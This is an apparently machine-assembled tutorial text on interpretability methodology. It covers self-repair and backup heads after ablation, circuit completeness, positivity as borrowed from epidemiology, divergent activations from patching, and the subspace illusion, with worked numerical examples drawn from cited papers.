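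Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards robustness to damage. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't required. They replaced the output of one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced a middle attention layer's output, the rest of the network made up for about 70% of the lost logit. A later attention layer contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less.

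Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the test to single heads and ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

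Part of the self-repair happens without any backup components. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor and everything left in the stream is scaled up. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the rescaling raises everything by 2%. The logit becomes 1.02 × (10 − 0.5) = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect could account for as much as 30% of self-repair.

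In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) retested the original backup heads. On their test sentences, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs after the removal lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response partly compensated for the removal. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

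### Backups and counterweights

A small drop after ablation does not show that another component has taken over. The other component may have been working against the head all along. In this invented example, the figures are contributions to a logit:

| Case | Head | Other component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact model | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Backup, head removed | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Counterweight, intact model | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
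| Counterweight, head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the head lowers the total by 0.3 in both cases. With a backup, the model keeps most of its ability, but with a counterweight, it loses the little ability it had.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair comes from counterweights that are always active. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found the one or two neurons that carried much of each model's verdict, then shifted them in steps from their values on one statement to their values on its opposite. A backup that switches on only after a loss should respond little at first and then rise, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to the shift. Most responses were close to straight lines, and lines fitted to three steps predicted two others with a median error of 9% of the response range. Of 81 downstream directions,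 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those moved against the verdict neurons. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven moved against the name signal.

Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked. This figure may be so much lower than Rushing and Nanda's because swapping values between matched statements doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm.

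These results are evidence against a sudden switch, at least on these tasks, but a backup can also be a counterweight. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by the slope of its response, so a head that already helps a little, and helps more as the name movers weaken, also qualifies. The backups that Gong and colleagues measured fit this description, since they were contributing 0.57 before the removal.

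Both kinds of response can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads one by one from Pythia-410M. As they were removed, the backup response grew, and the heads that normally suppress copied tokens gradually stopped suppressing them. Cutting only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so the backups were not simply reacting to the loss of that input.

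### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Detecting overdetermination by components that are active together requires different evidence. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in the connections between GPT-2 small's components. To AND and OR gates they added a third type, the ADDER, in which each input contributes separately. They searched for circuits by both noising and denoising, then labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did.

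To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one OR connection did little damage, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. OR connections into a component mostly came from heads with the same function, while AND connections came from heads with different functions. For example, several heads that detect the repeated name fed one S-inhibition head through OR connections.

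This is the closest evidence here to the overdetermination that Mueller had found missing, but the labels are approximate. A search that keeps more connections than the other can mislabel ADDER connections. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping about the same number in each. ADDER gates contributed most to the output, which fits Mueller's expectation that the effects of similar components usually add together. The proportions of the three types depended on the search method, so they are poor evidence about the model.

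The OR structure also explains why searches can return different circuits. A common method tests connections one at a time and permanently removes any that seem not to matter. If it tests A first in an OR network, it detects no effect and removes A. B is then essential, so it stays. Testing B first would leave A instead. Either circuit reproduces the output, so several circuits can fit the same evidence.

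Chen and colleagues compared circuits found by noising alone with circuits found by combining noising and denoising on three tasks: naming the recipient, choosing a later year, and grammatical agreement. At equal sizes, removing the combined circuit damaged performance more, which suggests that it left fewer alternative routes. The combined circuits were also more stable. With one search method and circuits of 1,000 connections for naming the recipient, the average number of differences between runs fell by about 90. Both kinds of circuit reproduced the model's output about equally well, so a test of reproduction would not have revealed the routes missing from the noising-only circuits.

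### The cost of searching for combinations

Running both noising and denoising only doubles the number of patches, but it can still miss components that matter, and not only dormant backups. Suppose the output is 1 if A and B are both 1, or if C and D are both 1, with all four components in parallel. Noising any one component leaves the other pair intact, and denoising any one leaves its partner at 0, so none of the eight single patches has an effect. Patching pairs solves the problem, because denoising A and B together restores the output and noising A and C together breaks it.

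The number of possible sets grows quickly. These are the figures for GPT-2 small's 144 heads, with one sentence, one direction and 1,000 runs per second:

| Sets tested | Number of sets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 | Under 1 second |
| Pairs | 10,296 | 10 seconds |
| Sets of three | 487,344 | 8 minutes |
| Sets of four | 17,178,876 | 5 hours |
| Sets of eleven | About 9 × 10¹⁵ | 300,000 years |
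| All subsets | 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³ | 7 × 10³² years |

The three name movers and their eight backups form a set of eleven.

Restricting the search to a known circuit reduces the number of subsets to test, but can still leave too many. Wang and colleagues required their 26-head circuit and the full model to respond similarly to the removal of any subset of the circuit, which gives 2²⁶ (about 67 million) subsets. They tested random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small discrepancies. A greedy search, which added one head at a time to maximize the discrepancy, found subsets where it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads matched the intact model's logit difference more closely than the 26-head circuit did, but testing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete.

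For researchers who already know the main components, Gong and colleagues offer a method that takes less computation. They measure each remaining head's ablation effect twice, once with the main components present and once without them, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. For the 141 heads other than the name movers, this takes 284 evaluations, including two reference runs. The ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depended on which heads they removed.

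The method was less accurate at predicting repair elsewhere. Its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four types of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a main component to start from, which no single patch would identify in the network with two pairs.

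## Positivity: must the patched state be one that could occur?

A patched run might combine activations that never occur together on any single input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a clean value may be incompatible with the context it is patched into. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when some group of patients never receives one of the treatments they want to compare, and they call the condition that rules this out *positivity*.

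### What positivity requires

Let A be the treatment and L the characteristics that a study adjusts for, such as age and severity of illness. Positivity holds if

P(A = a | L = l) > 0

for every treatment value a that the study compares and every combination of characteristics l that occurs in the population. If the treatment is a continuous quantity, such as a dose, every exact value has probability zero. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) therefore states the condition with a probability density instead.

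A violation is *deterministic* if the group cannot receive the treatment. Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, give an example from stroke care. Guidelines generally rule out clot-dissolving drugs more than 24 hours after a stroke, so a registry of patients treated under those guidelines would include nobody who received the drugs that late, however large the registry was. A violation is *random* if the group could receive the treatment but nobody in the data happened to. For instance, a study might include some younger and older people who had a clot removed surgically, but nobody aged 70 to 73 who had the procedure.

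Researchers can't always tell from the data which kind of violation they have. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, illustrate this with an invented sample of 246 people, divided into four groups by two characteristics:

| Group | Treated people | Share with the outcome | Untreated people | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 41% | 50 | 36% |
| 2 | 38 | 24% | 26 | 42% |
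| 3 | 75 | 20% | 25 | 44% |
| 4 | 15 | 47% | 0 | Undefined |

People in group 4 may always receive the treatment, or 1% of them may go without it. In the second case, a sample of 15 would still have an 86% chance of containing no untreated people.

### Why the estimate rests on extrapolation

To compare treating everyone with treating nobody, we need to know how often people in group 4 would have the outcome without treatment. The sample has no information about this, so the rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Even if we ignore sampling error and assume no confounding within the groups, the overall rate without treatment could be anywhere from 38.7% to 44.8%. The rate with treatment is 28.4%, so the treatment lowers it by 10.3 to 16.4 percentage points.

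A more precise answer needs an extra assumption. Zivich and colleagues describe a regression model that assumes the two characteristics do not interact in their effect on the probability of treatment. The model uses the other three groups to give people in group 4 a non-zero probability of going untreated. But if the assumption is wrong, the error can't be detected from the sample, because it has no untreated people in group 4.

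More flexible methods don't remove the need for assumptions. Zivich and colleagues tried a random forest, a machine-learning method that sorts people into small groups. With a minimum of ten people per group, the estimates were close to the regression's. When the minimum was five, the method could estimate the probability of going untreated as zero, and the calculation then divided by zero.

Gaps in the data are safer to fill when there are observations on both sides. Researchers can cautiously estimate what happens at ages 70 to 73 from people younger and older than that. They have no data on people beyond the 24-hour limit, and Churilov and colleagues describe estimates there as "extrapolating into emptiness".

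Very small treatment probabilities also cause problems. One common method weights each person by one divided by the probability of the treatment they received, so someone with a probability of 1% counts as 100 people. Simulations in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* (Spreafico, 2025) showed that even minor near-violations could make estimates unstable, and that capping the weights too aggressively added bias.

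Violating positivity can change a result more than other choices in an analysis do. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* compares two drugs for multiple sclerosis, natalizumab and fingolimod. The alternative analysis whose result differed most from the main one included patients from before fingolimod became available, who could not have received it. Many researchers nevertheless overlook positivity. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviews 79 studies, 54 of which neither mentioned the assumption nor reported checking for violations.

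### From estimation to relevance

Does positivity matter for activation patching? The argument that follows is a reconstruction, not a published result.

In observational research, positivity makes estimation possible because it ensures that every relevant group includes people who received each treatment. A patching researcher can produce any state she wants to study, as if an epidemiologist could withhold treatment from the people in group 4 and see what happened. Estimation is therefore not the obstacle, but positivity returns as a question of relevance:

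1. The researcher wants to know how the network works when it runs normally.
2. A patch can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal running.
3. Two networks can respond identically to every state that does occur and differently to this one.
4. The output after the patch may therefore depend on a response that plays no part in normal running.

The third step has a counterpart in probability theory. Dawid and Constantinou (2014), in *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability*, note that an expected outcome is not uniquely defined for a history with probability zero. It can take any value without changing the probabilities of anything that does occur. A network's weights do determine its response to an impossible state, but if that state never occurred in training, nothing in training directly selected for a sensible response.

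The argument shows only that the result *may* be irrelevant. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* says that experiments fundamentally assume patched states are realistic, often without testing this. It also says that some unrealistic states are harmless and that the harm depends on the claim being made.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose a network reads sentences that are entirely in English or entirely in French, with each language equally likely. It computes two features. A is 1 if the first half of the sentence is French and 0 if it is English, and B is defined the same way for the second half. Each feature is 1 with probability 0.5, but if we patch A alone from a French sentence into an English one, the pair (A, B) becomes (1, 0), which has probability zero.

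Here are four ways the network might compute its output, Y:

| Mechanism | English run (0, 0) | French run (1, 1) | Patched run (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y = (A + B) / 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Y = A, plus 4 if A and B differ | 0 | 1 | 5 |

All four mechanisms give the same outputs on ordinary sentences, so observing those outputs can't distinguish between them. The patch gives a different result for each mechanism. This is a serious objection to any rule that patched states must be possible. When two features always agree, an experiment to find out which one the output depends on has to separate them, and that creates an impossible state.

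The last row shows why the rule is still tempting. A researcher would be right to conclude from this patch that the output depends on A, but wrong to conclude that A normally contributes 5, because most of that figure comes from a mismatch that never occurs.

### What the probability is conditioned on

Whether the patch violates positivity depends on what we hold fixed when we calculate the probability. For an English sentence, there are three possibilities:

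| Held fixed | Probability that A = 1 | Does positivity hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | Yes |
| The other feature, B = 0 | 0 | No |
| The exact sentence | 0 | No |

Holding the exact sentence fixed makes positivity too strict. A deterministic network produces only one activation at each site for a given input, so any patch that changes the activation violates positivity. If nothing is held fixed, positivity requires only that the activation be within the site's own range. This is too lenient for many purposes, because any activation copied from an ordinary run passes, however badly it fits the run that receives it.

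Holding the other activations fixed raises the question of whether the parts of the patched state could occur together. For example, a patch to GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads can make those heads steer attention away from "Mary" while the outputs of earlier heads still mark "John" as the repeated name. Each of these happens in ordinary sentences, but they may never happen together.

This test is too strict if we hold the exact values of all the other activations fixed. Different texts usually produce different activations, so those values may identify the text, and then only the original activation would pass. For the test to be useful, we have to describe the other activations more coarsely, for instance by the features they carry.

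For patching, the relevant features to include in L are those that change how the network responds to the patched activation. In epidemiology, L contains the characteristics that researchers must adjust for to remove confounding, but a patch overrides whatever would normally have determined the activation, so there is no confounding to remove. In the third mechanism, (A + B) / 2, raising A from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 whatever the value of B, so the impossible pair still gives the right figure for A, but in the fourth mechanism the response to A depends heavily on B.

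Researchers rarely know which features interact, but comparing noising and denoising can reveal signs of an interaction. In the fourth mechanism, changing A from 0 to 1 in an English run raises the output by 5. Changing A from 1 to 0 in a French run also raises the output, from 1 to 4. If A raised the output in both languages, the second change would have lowered it.

The probability also depends on which inputs we consider. Suppose 2% of the sentences switch language halfway through, half of them from French to English. The pair (1, 0) then has probability 0.01. Among sentences whose second half is English, A is 1 with probability 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the same patch no longer violates positivity.

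Someone studying a network can often write such a sentence herself. If an ordinary run on it produces (1, 0), the gap came only from the dataset, like a random violation in a medical study. The run also shows how the network responds to the mismatch without a patch. If the network instead computes B by copying A, no sentence can separate them, and the violation is deterministic. Failing to find a suitable sentence doesn't prove that the violation is deterministic, just as seeing 15 treated people in group 4 doesn't prove that everyone in the group receives treatment.

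### Settings that a system rules out

Some combinations of values are impossible by definition. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, borrow Spirtes and Scheines's example of LDL, HDL and total cholesterol. Standard causal models allow interventions on all three at once, so someone could set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, although 120 and 70 make 190. To exclude such cases, Beckers and colleagues add *constraints*, which specify which combinations are allowed. An intervention that can only lead to a forbidden combination has no solution.

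In another of their examples, two variables give the same temperature, one in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit. The temperature is 35°C, and a patient gets heatstroke at 40°C or above. Suppose we set the Fahrenheit variable to 104 (equivalent to 40°C) but leave the Celsius variable at 35. No allowed state contains both values, so any claim about the result is vacuously true, including both "the patient gets heatstroke" and "the patient does not get heatstroke". Beckers and colleagues solve this with an operation that *disconnects* the Celsius variable from its causal equation. The Celsius variable can then change to 40 to match the Fahrenheit variable, and the patient gets heatstroke.

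The meaning of an intervention can depend on what we disconnect. Suppose we set the first coordinate of the point (3, 4) to 6. If the second coordinate stays fixed, the point moves to (6, 4). If its direction from the origin stays fixed, it moves to (6, 8). If its distance from the origin must remain 5, no such point exists.

We can extend this approach to the network by adding the constraint A = B. Patching A alone into an English run then has no solution. If we disconnect B, it changes along with A, which is equivalent to patching both features. The state becomes (1, 1), and the output is 1 under all four mechanisms. This avoids the impossible state, but we can no longer tell which feature the network uses.

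However, A = B is a different sort of constraint from the one on cholesterol. Total cholesterol cannot change unless at least one of its parts does. A and B agree only because of the sentences given to the network, or because of how it computes the features, and a patch can easily make them differ. Adding A = B as a constraint therefore assumes that mismatched states are irrelevant, which is the point in dispute. Beckers and colleagues write that researchers in causal abstraction disallow interventions that people cannot perform or that are not meaningful. People can perform this patch, so the reason for disallowing it must be that its result would not be meaningful. Beckers and colleagues say that the field still needs a more systematic account of which interventions are meaningful.

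They also suggest relaxing constraints to accept any state within a chosen distance of an allowed one. This would suit activations, because an average of several vectors will rarely match a naturally occurring one exactly.

### Epidemiology's remedies and their counterparts in patching

When positivity fails, epidemiologists often change the *estimand*, the quantity they are trying to estimate. The patching counterparts below are analogies, and they also change the question the experiment answers.

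**Restricting the population.** Zivich and colleagues suggest leaving out the group with the deterministic violation. Without group 4 in their example, treatment lowers the outcome rate by 14.0 percentage points, but this figure describes only the other 231 people. A patching researcher can also keep only pairs of inputs whose combined state could occur. If some sentences switch from French to English, she can patch A from one of them into an English sentence, but the result describes only such pairs. If A and B always agree, no suitable pairs remain.

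Trimming removes people whose estimated probability of treatment is too close to 0 or 1. *Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) points out that the estimand then depends on the sample, because the estimated probabilities determine which group it describes. In patching, researchers could discard patched states that are too far from any natural state, but their answer would depend on how they measured distance and where they set the cutoff. They should also report how many patches they discarded, since those might include the ones with the largest effects.

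*Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (Hoffman, Salazar-Barreto and colleagues, 2023) describes interventions that adjust the treatment each person would have received anyway, such as making lung operations 15 minutes shorter instead of giving them all the same length. Positivity then requires only that similar patients could have operations of the new length. Shortening the shortest operations would still violate this, so the example changes only those that last more than an hour. A patching researcher could similarly move an activation a small step from its original value towards the donor's, stopping before it leaves the natural range. This measures the network's sensitivity to a small change, but it could miss the effect of a full replacement if later layers respond only above some threshold.

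**Changing the probability of treatment.** In *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, Bulbulia, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied how attending services affects well-being in New Zealand. Only 2–3% of non-attenders start attending in a given year, so the data could not support an estimate of what would happen if everyone attended. They instead asked what would happen if each person's probability of not attending were divided by five. For someone with a 3% chance of attending, this raises the chance to 1 − 0.97/5, or about 81%.

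*Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (2017) introduced a similar method, which multiplies the *odds* of treatment, the probability of receiving it divided by the probability of not receiving it. If p is the original probability and δ is the multiplier, the new probability is:

q = δp / (δp + 1 − p)

Multiplying the odds of attending by five raises a 3% chance to only about 13%. It also leaves a probability of zero at zero, so it doesn't require positivity. Dividing the probability of not attending by five also changes attendance by "a factor of five", but it is a very different change, because it would give someone who could never attend an 80% chance of attending.

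In patching, the counterpart is to draw the replacement activation at random from runs that match the recipient run in certain features. Redwood Research's *causal scrubbing* similarly replaces activations with random ones, subject to constraints from the dataset and the researcher's hypothesis about the network, and then measures how well the network still performs. The resulting states may still be unrealistic in ways that the hypothesis ignores. If no other run in the dataset has the required features, there is nothing to draw from, which is the same problem as the empty cell in group 4.

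These changes to the question can produce very different numbers. Suppose that Y = 2A + B, that 2% of sentences switch language as before, and that the recipient run is an English sentence with the pair (0, 0):

| Patch | Resulting state | Average change in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to 1 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Copy A and B from a French sentence | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Draw A at random from runs where B = 0 | (0, 0) in 98% of draws, (1, 0) in 2% | 0.04 |

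The last figure is small because B almost always determines A, so a random draw rarely changes A. A researcher who took 0.04 as a measure of how much the network relies on A would dismiss A, even though its weight is twice B's.

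## When off-distribution activations mislead

A patch that creates an impossible state can mislead a researcher or still give the right answer, as the example of the English and French sentences showed. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Satchel Grant and colleagues study how often patches produce activations outside the natural distribution, which they call *divergent*, and when these mislead researchers.

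### How patches leave the distribution

Suppose the natural activations at a site with two coordinates fill a disc with centre c and radius r. The activation is c + (u₁, u₂) in the donor run and c + (v₁, v₂) in the recipient run. If a researcher copies only the first coordinate from the donor, the patched activation is c + (u₁, v₂), which lies outside the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² > r².

Let the donor activation be the rightmost point of the disc, c + (r, 0), and the recipient activation the top point, c + (0, r). Both are natural, but the patched activation is c + (r, r), and its distance from the centre is:

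√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

This proves that some pairs of activations produce a divergent activation, but not that most do. If we draw both activations uniformly at random from the disc, about 9.5% of patched activations fall outside it.

Grant and colleagues extend the proof to any number of coordinates. If no patch left the set of natural activations, we could start from one natural activation and replace its coordinates one at a time, so the set would have to contain every combination of naturally occurring coordinate values. The only convex shapes (those that contain the straight line between any two of their points) that meet this condition are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

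Grant and colleagues also measured how patched activations diverge from natural ones in Llama-based language models, using three methods. *Mean-difference patching* adds the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features, which gives an imperfect copy. The third method, a version of distributed alignment search, copies coordinates after a learned rotation. They measured divergence with the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to match another cloud. For all three methods, this distance was greater between patched and natural activations than between two comparable sets of natural ones. They say this shows only that divergence is present, not that the methods or the findings from them are wrong.

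### Divergence that the network ignores

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. Suppose the later layers depend on two coordinates, a and b, only through their sum. Adding (5, −5) may move the activation far from any natural one, but the sum stays the same. A vector v is in the *null space* of the weight matrix W if Wv = 0, so W(h + v) = Wh for any activation h. Grant and colleagues generalise this to a *behavioural null space*, which contains every change that leaves the output the same for all the activations under consideration.

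Whether a divergence is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Adding (5, −5) does not affect a claim about the network's output, but it would ruin a measurement of how much *a* contributes to the sum. A change that leaves the final output the same may also alter the layers in between. Grant and colleagues therefore argue that no list of harmless divergences can be complete, because a different claim can change which ones are harmless.

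When features vary together, patching one of them can also produce a harmless divergence from natural activations. In an invented example, features a and b always have the same value, and the network's answer depends only on the sign of b. Patching b from a run with (a, b) = (1, 1) into a run with (3, 3) gives (3, 1), which never occurs naturally. The answer stays the same because b is still positive, so the mismatch doesn't undermine the claim that the sign of b controls the answer.

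### A unit that no natural input activates

Divergence is *pernicious* when it undermines the claim that the researcher wants to make. One way this happens is through a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive in natural states of the relevant kind but affects the output after a patch. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has four inputs and three units. Each unit uses a ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0:

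u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The average class-A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average class-B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the mean difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows of the table show what happens when we add it to the class-B states:

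| State | Inputs (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

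Both patched states score as class A, so the patch seems to succeed every time. In case 2, the score comes from u₁, which also produces the score in one of the natural class-A states. In case 1, it comes entirely from u₃:

0.5 + 0.5 − 1 − (−0.5) = 0.5

This unit is inactive in all four natural states, so the result in case 1 provides no evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

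### Moving the patched state back

One proposed safeguard is to move the patched activation to the nearest point in the *convex hull* of the natural class-A activations, which contains all their weighted averages. With two class-A states, the hull is the line segment between them, and the nearest point to each patched state is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The score there is 0 because all three units are at exactly 0. Grant and colleagues say this confirms that the original effect came from divergence.

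That conclusion is too strong. The midpoint is the average of two class-A states, but the network doesn't put it in class A. Every other point on the segment has a positive score, and the projection happens to land on the one exception. A convex hull can contain states that never occur naturally. The projection also removes the effect in case 2, which didn't involve the hidden unit, so losing an effect after projection doesn't prove that the effect came from a hidden pathway.

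Grant and colleagues also suggest checking which ReLU units are active. In this example, that works better because it flags u₃ in case 1 and nothing in case 2. This check is harder to apply to models like GPT-2, which use a smoother function than ReLU. Their units are rarely exactly 0, so the researcher has to decide how small an activation counts as inactive.

### Changes that appear only in other contexts

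A patch can also cause a *dormant behavioural change*, which has no visible effect in some contexts but changes the output in others. Grant and colleagues show this by adding a third class to the network, along with a number c that comes from the context:

score for A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

score for B = 0.25

score for C = u₃ + c − 1

The highest score wins, and A wins a tie with B or C. In the patched version of case 1, u₃ is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network therefore answers A if c is 0.75 or less, and C if c is higher. In natural states, u₃ is 0 and C scores only c − 1, so C cannot win unless c is above 1.25. (Grant and colleagues give this threshold as 1, but C also has to beat B's score of 0.25.)

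When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the patched network gives an answer it would not give in any natural state. A researcher who tested the patch only with c = 0.5 would see the expected answer, A, and no sign of a problem.

Nobody can test a patch in every possible context. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and testing the patch in varied contexts. For cases where harmlessness means having no effect on behaviour, they also outline a procedure:

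1. Find the natural activations closest to the patched one, and fit a flat surface through them.
2. Take the part of the patched activation that sticks out from this surface.
3. Add that part to a wide range of natural activations.
4. Call the divergence harmless if the output never changes by more than a chosen tolerance.

If we apply this procedure to the four-input network, with the two class-A states as the closest activations and a small tolerance, it labels both patches harmful, even though only one of them used the hidden unit. It can also miss a dormant change if the activations in step 3 don't include the context that reveals it.

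### Training patches to stay closer to natural activations

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce divergence during distributed alignment search. The method normally adjusts its rotation only to make the patched network give the right answers, so it has no reason to prefer natural activations. They added a second objective, the *counterfactual latent loss*. For each patch, they work out which values the algorithm's variables should have afterwards, then average the natural activations from inputs that have those values. If ĥ is the patched activation and t is this average, the loss is:

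½ × (distance between ĥ and t)² − ½ × (cosine similarity of ĥ and t)

The cosine similarity measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, so the loss is lowest when ĥ equals t. The researcher multiplies this loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual objective. In a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama, small values of this weight reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the accuracy of the patches.

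They then tested a version that applies only to the coordinates carrying the algorithm's variables and doesn't use the network's answers at all. They trained a small network on artificial activations, with two meaningful coordinates, 16 coordinates of noise and ten classes:

| Training objective | Earth mover's distance | Accuracy of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Counterfactual latent loss only | 0.007 | 99.88% |

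Accuracy was almost the same, but divergence fell by more than three-quarters. In a harder test, the rotation was learned on one group of classes and used on another group with different spacing, and the counterfactual latent loss gave higher accuracy. Across 30 training runs, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the unfamiliar classes. This is a correlation across runs with three different training objectives, so divergence may not have caused the lower accuracy.

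The paper reports that the modified loss has worked only in simple artificial settings and that it reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike. Less divergence lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it. The paper also gives no general method for telling which divergences are pernicious.

The loss's target can also be a state that the network never naturally reaches. In the four-input network, if the algorithm's only variable is the class, the target for class A is the average of the two class-A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The network never naturally reaches this state and doesn't classify it as A. An average is a safer target when the natural activations for each value of the variable form a single compact cluster.

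### The subspace illusion

In the examples so far, a patch pushed the whole activation into an unusual state. A patch along one direction can mislead in a different way, because one part of the direction can carry the information while another part affects the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) called this an interpretability illusion.

To patch along a direction, the researcher changes only how far the activation extends along a vector v of length 1. If h is the recipient's activation and h' is the donor's, the patched activation is:

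h + (v · h' − v · h) v

The dot products measure how far each activation extends along v. The illusion needs two directions at right angles to each other:

- A *disconnected* direction differs between the two inputs, but nothing later in the network uses it.
- A *dormant* direction has the same value on both inputs, but the output would change if its value did.

Patching along either the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone has no effect. But if v points halfway between them, the difference along the disconnected direction determines the size of the patch, and the patch also moves the activation along the dormant direction. The output then changes as if the network normally used v.

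Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units, with h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Nothing uses h₁, and h₂ is always 0, so the number reaches the output only through h₃. Suppose that x is 1 in the recipient run and 5 in the donor run:

| Patch | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
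| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along v is 4/√2. The patch therefore adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the recipient's activation. The new value of h₂ contributes 4 to the output, and h₃ still contributes 1. The patch gives exactly the donor's answer, even though v has no component along h₃, the only unit that normally carries x.

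### Evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the recipient. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, to try to make the model choose the wrong name. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction in the MLP of layer 8 (counting from 0). This MLP sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and earlier work had found it contributed little to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream just after the same layer.

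The MLP is a likely place for disconnected directions. It has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in these dimensions and patched along what remained. For the residual stream, they instead removed the part that doesn't affect where the three name movers attend. If a direction carries information that the model uses, patching should have nearly the same effect after the removal.

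| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Model chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

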